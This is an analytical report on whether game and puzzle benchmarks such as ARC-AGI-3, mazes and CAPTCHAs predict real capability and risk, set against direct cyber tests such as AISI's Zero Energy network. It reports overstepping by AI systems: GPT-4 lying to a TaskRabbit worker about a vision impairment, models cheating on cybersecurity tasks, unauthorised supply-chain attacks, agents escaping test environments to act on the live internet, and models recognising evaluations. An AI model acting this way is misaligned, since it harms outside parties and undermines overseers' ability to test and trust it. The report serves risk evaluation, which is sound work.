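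But all the ARC-AGI-3 games share a format, and developers can train for a format without seeing the hidden games. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes a simple way to do this for its earlier puzzles. Developers have a model write new puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the reasoning, and repeat, perhaps millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but weaker evidence of deliberate training, because the puzzles had been public since 2019.

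For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tried to address this by making the hidden games different from the public ones and scoring only general-purpose systems that nobody had specially prepared. It can ensure that the games differ but not that a system was unprepared, because it can't inspect a company's training data. The first premise therefore holds fairly well for the rules of the hidden games but is doubtful for their format. A test whose format was published after the model's training ended would avoid the problem.

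### Inference, recall and search

An agent can also solve a new puzzle without inferring what the designers intended. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the HexSum maze with a search program, the assistant Tag beat "I'm Not a Robot" by rewriting the page, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished an ARC-AGI-3 level with a false theory of how the level worked.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two conditions that a test of agents has to meet. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring program reports a success only when the agent succeeded. Of the ten popular benchmarks assessed, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. In τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, some airline requests are deliberately impossible,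 such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is to change nothing. An agent that returned only empty replies was credited with solving 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

Errors in a test can also make agents look worse than they are, such as when a website's rate limit stops them from finishing. Zhu and colleagues recommend running an automatic solver to confirm that every task is possible, and examining odd results such as failures on easy tasks. The puzzle tests vary in how well they guard against errors. The MultiNet mazes have an exact solver, and ARC Prize checks its games against random play. In EscapeCraft, agents sometimes picked up keys by accident.

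*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) raises a related objection to ARC-AGI-3, reporting that unintelligent strategies, such as repeating a single action, can win all 25 public games. If so, a win on a public game doesn't by itself demonstrate understanding. However, random play scored zero in the same study, so acting blindly isn't enough to earn credit. The objection also doesn't cover the hidden games, which the official scores come from. And on s5i5, a public game, Astra's notes contain ordered plans, which are hard to explain as blind repetition.

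A sharper criticism comes from Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, who tested whether models that solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have really learned the rules. They took 400 puzzles and, besides the usual question, asked each model to do five things with each rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five examples follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

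Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, answered the usual question correctly for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but completed all five other tasks for only 21% to 58%.

Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task has only a 59% chance of passing all five (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues recognise this, and put more weight on cases in which a model wrote a correct program for the rule and then broke the rule in another task. But each task ran in a separate conversation, so the model may have found the rule in one and missed it in the next. That would be unreliability, not necessarily a failure to use a rule it had understood. GPT-5.4's results fit this explanation, since it passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both.

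On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models completed all five tasks 1% to 8% of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that those models understood the rules well, although the new puzzles were probably harder and most models ran at low reasoning effort. The result can't show how far the models were behind people, because the researchers didn't test people on the five tasks. The models also predate Astra and the others that later did well on ARC-AGI-3.

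### Whether scores predict anything else

Testing the third premise means testing construct validity. Researchers do this by checking whether scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, predict performance outside the test, and stay the same when only surface features change. Most benchmarks get few of these checks. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35% included a comparison to similar benchmarks and 31% a comparison to a more realistic setting. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

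In 2019, Chollet listed ARC's validity as "not established" and called his own predictions about what a successful solver could do "highly speculative". He was optimistic mainly because similar intelligence tests predict how well people do at many other tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also notes ARC's resemblance to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known test in which people complete visual patterns. But a correlation found among people may not hold among machines, for the same reason that chess skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program.

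Chollet proposed to study the question once machines could solve ARC. They now can, but nobody seems to have published a study of whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict performance on practical work. *ARC-AGI-3* comes closest, arguing from history that progress on the two earlier tests signalled the arrival of reasoning models and useful coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. The timing fits, but scores on many other tests rose over the same period. Scores on the ARC tests don't even predict each other very well, since some models that do well on ARC-AGI-1 score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

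*lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' scores on five other games with their scores on 20 benchmarks. Sokoban scores correlated positively with maths and coding scores, and Tetris and 2048 scores correlated positively with scores on puzzle collections, including EnigmaEval. But with only eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and among 100 pairs of tests, some could reach it by chance. Models that are better overall also tend to do better on everything, so a positive correlation doesn't show that two tests depend on the same specific ability.

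The most direct comparison with real scenes comes from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Game2Real-Bench*. They gave 25 vision-language models 1,000 questions about toy games and 400 about real photographs and videos, such as pictures of furniture assembly. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.935, which is very high. But the models ranged from tiny ones with two billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol, and almost any two tests would separate models that different. The relationship is much less clear among the four best models, whose average scores follow from the published results:

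| Model | Toy games | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point lead over Gemini on the games disappears on the real scenes. Game scores may therefore be little help in choosing between strong models, though they can be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones. The real-scene tests also consist of questions about pictures, and answering those isn't the same as doing a job.

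Liu and colleagues also showed four models a solved game puzzle before each real-scene question. This raised scores on questions about satisfying constraints by about five points on average and lowered scores on questions about fine visual details by about the same amount. Overall, the models did slightly worse. But this is a weak test of transfer, because one randomly chosen example gives a model very little to learn from.

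A better test is to train a model on a game and then try it on other tasks, because training directly changes the model's skill at the game. *lmgame-Bench* did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, using simplified versions of Sokoban and Tetris. The table gives the model's scores on four other tasks.

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to stack blocks on a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
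| Simulated online shopping | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School maths problems | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

The skill carried over to other tasks that involve planning a sequence of moves, but not to maths or programming. The gain in shopping is the most interesting because shopping looks nothing like Sokoban. But both involve acting over many turns, and the model may simply have become better at that. These results support a limited version of the third premise, that game skill helps with tasks that have a similar structure.

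Unlike many practical tasks, games have fixed rules and a known goal of finding a solution that exists, and players can restart a level after a mistake and can tell when they have won. Somebody trying to find out why a shop is losing customers has none of these advantages. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models could automate work only where they had enough knowledge of the subject and developers had an exact way to check the results. A high score on a game doesn't contradict this, because games can be checked exactly. Closed worlds also make it possible to measure learning precisely, which would be much harder in a case like the shop's. ARC Prize accepts that its games leave out the open-endedness of the real world, and is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

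Changes in surface features give mixed results. When Han and colleagues redrew the ARC-AGI-3 games in three dimensions, GPT-5.6 Sol kept most of its skill but needed more than twice as many actions.

### Near-perfect scores and unsolved mazes

In November 2026, three leading models scored between 98% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. That same month, a study reported that three other models had succeeded in only six of 150 attempts at the MultiNet mazes, which look much simpler. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that models can master games with unknown rules, but the maze results suggest that they can't discover what a switch does.

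Most of the conflict disappears when the results are compared model by model. Claude Opus 4.8 solved four of its 50 mazes and scored only 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Qwen 3.6-27B solved one maze, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that an agent built on it scored 1.21 on the hidden games in ARC Prize's competition. Both models did badly on both tests. None of the three models that scored 98% or more on ARC-AGI-3 seems to have a published score on the mazes.

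The tests also differ in other ways:

| | MultiNet mazes | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6-27B | Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.2 |
| Input | Pictures | Boards written as numbers |
| Memory | Up to three earlier pictures and a summary of events | The model's notes, or its preserved reasoning and summaries, depending on the harness |
| Limit on actions | Three times the shortest solution, or 30 steps without a change | Five times the human baseline |

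The models solved far fewer mazes without a text description. But input format can't be the whole explanation for poor results, since Opus 4.8 received text on ARC-AGI-3 and still did badly. Memory matters too, since Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the harness that used OpenAI's memory features. The difference between models is at least as large. With the standard harness, Opus 5 scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8.

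Banwait argues that success at ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of the game ls20 in several forms. With the board as numbers, the model failed after 200 to 300 actions. With a picture of the same board, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, or six when it could also write code. People took about ten. Text helped in the mazes but hurt here, probably because the maze description stated where things were, while the board was a list of 4,096 numbers from which the model had to reconstruct every shape.

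Banwait ran each version only once, so this is a striking example rather than a measurement. He also found that the model solved a harder level after a briefing, but the briefing explained both the objects and how the game worked, so the model no longer had to see the objects or discover the rules for itself. In his own agent, which used a different model, turning on a computed description of the board raised efficiency on the public games only from 59.4% to 63.5%. This small gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that perception matters most.

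ARC Prize reaches the opposite conclusion in *ARC-AGI-3*, that reading the board isn't the limiting factor. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a version of one game with Duke University's harness. But that harness let the model process its past observations with Python code, so the model may not have had to read the numbers unaided. Neither argument is conclusive, and the answer probably differs between models.

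Running one of the November models, such as Fable 5.2, on the same 50 mazes with the original pictures, instructions and memory would best show why the results differ. If it solved most of them, the improvement in models would explain most of the difference. If it failed, researchers could add the text description and a longer memory one at a time. The test would be inexpensive, since Opus 4.8's attempts at all 50 mazes cost about $44. Guruprasad and colleagues also plan a text-only version of the mazes to separate perception from reasoning. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) suggests another maze test, AGI Maze, whose held-out levels would show whether methods that work on the public ARC-AGI-3 games carry over.

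A current model would probably solve most of the mazes. The maze agents could see the whole board. ARC-AGI-3 games are often more complicated, and they also require players to discover what unfamiliar objects do. But the claim about the mazes is a prediction, and the model could still have trouble with the pictures.

### What a failure can show

A genuine success shows that a model is capable of at least that much, but a failure is weaker evidence of its limits because the harness can also affect the result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the official harness and 99% with VISTA.

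Failures become stronger evidence as people try more set-ups. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and a capable model would succeed in any one set-up half the time. The chance that the model is capable falls to a third after one failure and to about 3% (1 in 33) after five. This assumes that the set-ups fail for unrelated reasons. Five harnesses that all discard the model's reasoning are closer to a single test, so their failures should count for much less.

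Success at one game proves that a model can play that game, but not that it can handle every task a person can. A single failure can refute the broader claim, provided most people can do the task and the researchers have made a serious effort to help the model succeed. Even with VISTA, for example, Sol did much worse than people on questions about tracing mazes and tangled lines. Better elicitation might close that gap, but until it does, the result is evidence that Sol's skill at the games didn't extend to a visual task that people find easy.

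## CAPTCHAs, computer use and direct tests of risk

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to stop programs from opening thousands of accounts, guessing passwords or buying up tickets. They rely on tasks that are easy for people and hard for software, such as reading a distorted word or picking out the photographs with a bus in them. Because CAPTCHAs protect real systems, skill at solving them is more directly linked to risk than skill at escape rooms, though the link is weaker than it looks.

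### A vision test that is also a lock

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI tested whether it could solve CAPTCHAs. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety report that came with the release, says that solving CAPTCHAs indicates that a model can solve puzzles and do complex visual reasoning. It also says that a powerful CAPTCHA breaker available to anyone might get bots past security measures and let AI systems use services meant for people.

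The test was probably easier than a real CAPTCHA. In accuracy tests of this kind, GPT-4V chose from five answers, so guessing alone would score 20%. A list of options can also raise a model's score a lot, as it did for o4-mini on clock puzzles. OpenAI separately searched a sample of early users' requests for ones like "solve this puzzle" to see how common CAPTCHA requests were, which an accuracy score can't show.

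In a safety test before its release in March 2023, GPT-4 got a human worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. In 2023, a Twitter user reported that Microsoft's Bing Chat could solve CAPTCHAs from images despite saying it wouldn't (AI Incident Database, *Incident 552*).

### What a model adds to a short script

*Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) compared models with ordinary software on CAPTCHAs from real websites. The researchers, from Bern University of Applied Sciences, used ten examples of each of three types. In the first, the user rotates the centre of a picture until it fits the surrounding ring; in the second, the user clicks on the only circle with a gap in it; and in the third, the user identifies which squares of a three-by-three grid contain insects. The table gives the number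 solved.

| | Rotation | Circle with a gap | Insects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Image-processing script | 10 | 10 | Not tested |

Gemini took about 67 seconds per rotation puzzle and the script took 0.006 seconds, about 11,000 times as fast. With only ten puzzles, the difference between seven and ten correct could be due to chance, but the difference in speed could not. GPT-4o and Grok did no better than guessing among the eight possible answers to each puzzle.

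The circle puzzles show the difference between seeing a target and clicking on it. Grok correctly described the open circle as a cyan ring in the lower centre of the picture but gave coordinates too far away to count as a click on it. It missed by 97 pixels on average, and the limit was 30. Gemini missed by an average of two pixels. Grok made a similar mistake on an insect puzzle when it wasn't reasoning. It said an insect was in the left square of the middle row, which is square 4, but answered 5.

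Fehrensen and Hubler also gave the models the script's answers to the rotation puzzles. GPT-4o and Grok accepted them and got all ten right. Gemini got eight right because it rejected two correct answers when the pictures on the website didn't line up perfectly. Adding a model to the script made solving these puzzles slower and sometimes less accurate.

These are older models. The researchers used GPT-4o because newer OpenAI models no longer let users fix the setting that controls random variation. Models have since become much better at clicking precisely. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items in screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%.

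But even a model that solved every rotation puzzle would add very little to the danger, because anyone who could write the script could already get past that CAPTCHA faster and more cheaply than with a model.

The insect puzzles give more reason for concern, because they require recognising things in photographs, pixel art and drawings, which the script couldn't do. But there are other ways to solve such puzzles. Fehrensen and Hubler cite earlier work in which specialised machine learning solved Google's reCAPTCHA almost perfectly. They also mention services that solve CAPTCHAs for customers, which they excluded partly on ethical and legal grounds. A general model can handle many types of puzzle without a new program for each, which is presumably why OpenAI's 2023 warning was about a general-purpose breaker.

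Solving the picture may also not be enough to get past a CAPTCHA. According to Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*, mainstream CAPTCHAs quietly track signals such as mouse movements and the timing of clicks. The Bern puzzles can't do this, because the sites that use them have to work for visitors who turn off JavaScript to avoid tracking. Astra's run through the 48-level CAPTCHA game is even weaker evidence that a model could get past a real CAPTCHA, because the game doesn't control access to anything.

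### From puzzles to office work

Computer use means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It is the practical task most like an escape room, because the agent looks at a picture, acts and looks again.

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a test of computer use with 108 long tasks in desktop and web applications. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. It listed Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%. OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and calculated the times from simulated delays.

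These are partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint an agent passes. An agent that passed nine of ten equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 90% without finishing any task. In results listed by the company Steel.dev, an agent from the company Simular has a partial score of 73.0% but completed only 28.25% of the tasks in full. If Astra's partial score and completion rate are related in the same way, it finishes fewer than a third of the tasks, though its failures could be spread across tasks quite differently.

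OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore probably at least as good as its predecessor at OSWorld 2.0, but nobody seems to have published its score on that test.

Computer use and the puzzles both require an agent to find small items in a picture, click on them accurately, keep track of what it has done and notice when an action has failed. The benchmark paper *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents of the time rarely failed at basic control of the screen, but they lost track of constraints and skipped checks. They struggled most when a task depended on hidden information they had to recover. VisEscape agents had similar trouble when a lock depended on a picture on another wall.

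Office work also includes things that the puzzle rooms leave out. *OSWorld2.0* found that agents missed information that arrived mid-task and guessed when they should have asked the user. An escape room has no user to ask, and a wrong guess at a code wastes a step or two, which is much less serious than deleting the wrong customer's record.

Scores on interactive puzzles and computer-use tests can also diverge. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but led by only seven points on OSWorld 2.0. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, because ARC Prize's formula squares inefficiency, while partial credit on OSWorld 2.0 narrows the gap between agents. Still, anyone judging by ARC-AGI-3 alone would have greatly underestimated Sol's skill with ordinary software.

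### What a claim about risk needs

A test showing that a model can escape a virtual room would support the conclusion that the model is dangerous to deploy only if combined with evidence about reliability, propensity, access, safeguards and what attackers can already do. OpenAI made a similar point about disinformation in the GPT-4V system card, writing that a proper risk assessment would also have to consider who was using the model, how widely the output spread and what protections were in place.

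An escape-room result is evidence of risk only if the capability it shows is relevant to some harm. An escape shows that the model can search a simulated room, collect a key and use it on a door. A criminal doesn't need a model for any of that. A more general ability, such as carrying out a long plan with hidden steps, would be useful to a criminal, but there is little evidence that it carries over from games to other work.

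A business needs an agent that succeeds nearly every time, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts, an attacker who can try five times without anyone noticing has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). A low escape rate therefore offers little reassurance about misuse, unless failed attempts raise an alarm or lock the attacker out. Puzzle benchmarks usually let the agent fail without such consequences.

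Escaping a room or solving a CAPTCHA on instruction does not show that an agent has a harmful propensity. *TuringSpace* (2026) tells Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash that the user has authorised them to solve the puzzles, and instructs them not to stop for confirmation. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it does not test whether the models would solve a CAPTCHA without permission.

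Tests of propensity give a model the opportunity to take a forbidden option and check whether it does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder, all five tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This is similar to an agent looking up the code in the game's files instead of solving the puzzle.

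Results like these depend heavily on the situation. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But in late September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks reach a target through the software it depends on. The two findings can both be true because the tests offered different opportunities to exceed permission, so neither shows whether Astra stays within its limits in general.

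Testing how a model tends to behave is also getting harder. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Access includes the systems a model can act on and the people who can interact with it. An escape-room agent can affect only the objects in the room, but a computer-use agent may have someone's email, files and payment details, so a mistake or a harmful choice has real consequences. OpenAI tests this risk more directly with business scenarios in which an agent might expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes in 2.4% of these cases and Sol in 22.0%. OpenAI chose especially hard cases, so the rates should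 be lower in ordinary work, but an agent that handles thousands of tasks could still cause many incidents.

Developers can limit who uses a model, as OpenAI did when it first released Astra to a small set of organisations. They can't do this once a model's weights are available to download. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

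Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what users do with it. A virtual room tests neither, because it involves no harmful requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to talk models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If refusals were independent, someone who made ten different attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on those it considers high-risk.

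The risk that a model adds is the difference between what attackers can do with it and without it. If a script already gets past a CAPTCHA 95% of the time, a model can raise the success rate by at most five percentage points. This comparison hardly makes sense for a virtual escape room, because attackers have no reason to solve one.

How much each component matters depends on the danger. Access, safeguards and existing tools matter most when the worry is that a person will misuse the model, and the model's own propensity then matters mainly through whether it refuses. Propensity and the agent's own access matter far more when the worry is that an agent will do something harmful that nobody asked for. A developer can learn little about either danger from a model's escape from a virtual room, beyond a small part of the model's capability.

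### Leaving the room and leaving the test

People also use the word "escape" when an agent in a test environment reaches computers that the testers meant to keep separate from it. This is much more serious than escaping a virtual room, where the agent only changes a value in the game from locked to unlocked. The game is designed to allow that change, which gives the agent no more access to the outside world.

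In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

AISI had a related incident in July, when it ran 122 trials of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten trials an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of these used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some used GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations that neither company sells. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with caution, and ten runs of one exercise can't show how often this happens in general. But unlike success in escape rooms, the incident is direct evidence that capable agents sometimes go beyond the task they were given.

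### A company network instead of a room

Instead of inferring risk from a puzzle, evaluators can test something close to the harmful task. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI strengthened the network's defences and didn't plant any route through them, so unlike an escape room, it had no intended solution. AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

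Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which is good evidence of reliability there, unlike a single recorded success. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate starts at about 76%, so it very probably succeeds on this network at least three times in four. Because all the runs used the same network, they don't show how reliable the model is on others.

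Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and some of its security features were off for technical reasons. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A set-up error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result therefore shows what the models can do from partly inside the network, and is weaker evidence that they could get in from outside.

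Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI believes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The successes do set a lower bound on the models' capability under these conditions, but not on how often a real attack would succeed, because defenders who respond could lower that rate.

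Even this test leaves much of the risk claim unsettled. The agents were following instructions, so it didn't measure whether they would attack without being told to, and AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, a conclusion nobody could reasonably have drawn from escape-room results.

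The result also bears on how OpenAI classifies its models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy gave the agents such a goal and a hardened network, though AISI's set-up error also gave them a head start.

A test that covers a whole task can reveal differences between models that tests of separate skills miss. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, reports both kinds of test. In the tests of individual skills, Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and Sol scored 94%. At evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. On Zero Energy, where an agent had to combine many steps, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. As in long escape rooms, small differences at each step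 can add up to a large difference over the whole task.

Irregular also found no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the targets were different, and some of Zero Energy's protections were off. Together, the results suggest that Astra is dangerous to many systems and that strong, complete defences still help.

### When a puzzle is worth running

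Direct tests of risk are slow to build. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in every run. Direct tests also need secure facilities, as the July incident showed, and often a version of the model without safeguards, which most researchers can't get. A puzzle has no real target, so anyone with ordinary access to a model can safely test it on a puzzle the day the model is released.

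Some puzzles are also very cheap, such as VisEscape and the MultiNet mazes, which cost about $50 or less per model. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would cost more, about $2,000 at the median price, but that is still far less than ARC Prize spent on any of its runs of GPT-6 Astra. Puzzles mainly save the time and expertise needed to build the test.

A puzzle is most useful as an early signal when it requires a specific skill that the dangerous task also requires, such as recovering hidden information over many steps. Scores have to leave room for improvement, and testers have to use the same harness for each new model, or they could mistake a better memory system for a better model. A sudden rise in scores is then a good reason to run a direct test sooner. Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 in September would have been such a signal, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results.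 One match isn't enough to show that the puzzle predicts cyber ability, but following up a false alarm takes little work if the direct test already exists.

Developers shouldn't skip a direct test of a risk because a model scores low on a puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A developer who had used the ARC-AGI-3 score to decide whether Sol needed cybersecurity testing would have wrongly skipped it.
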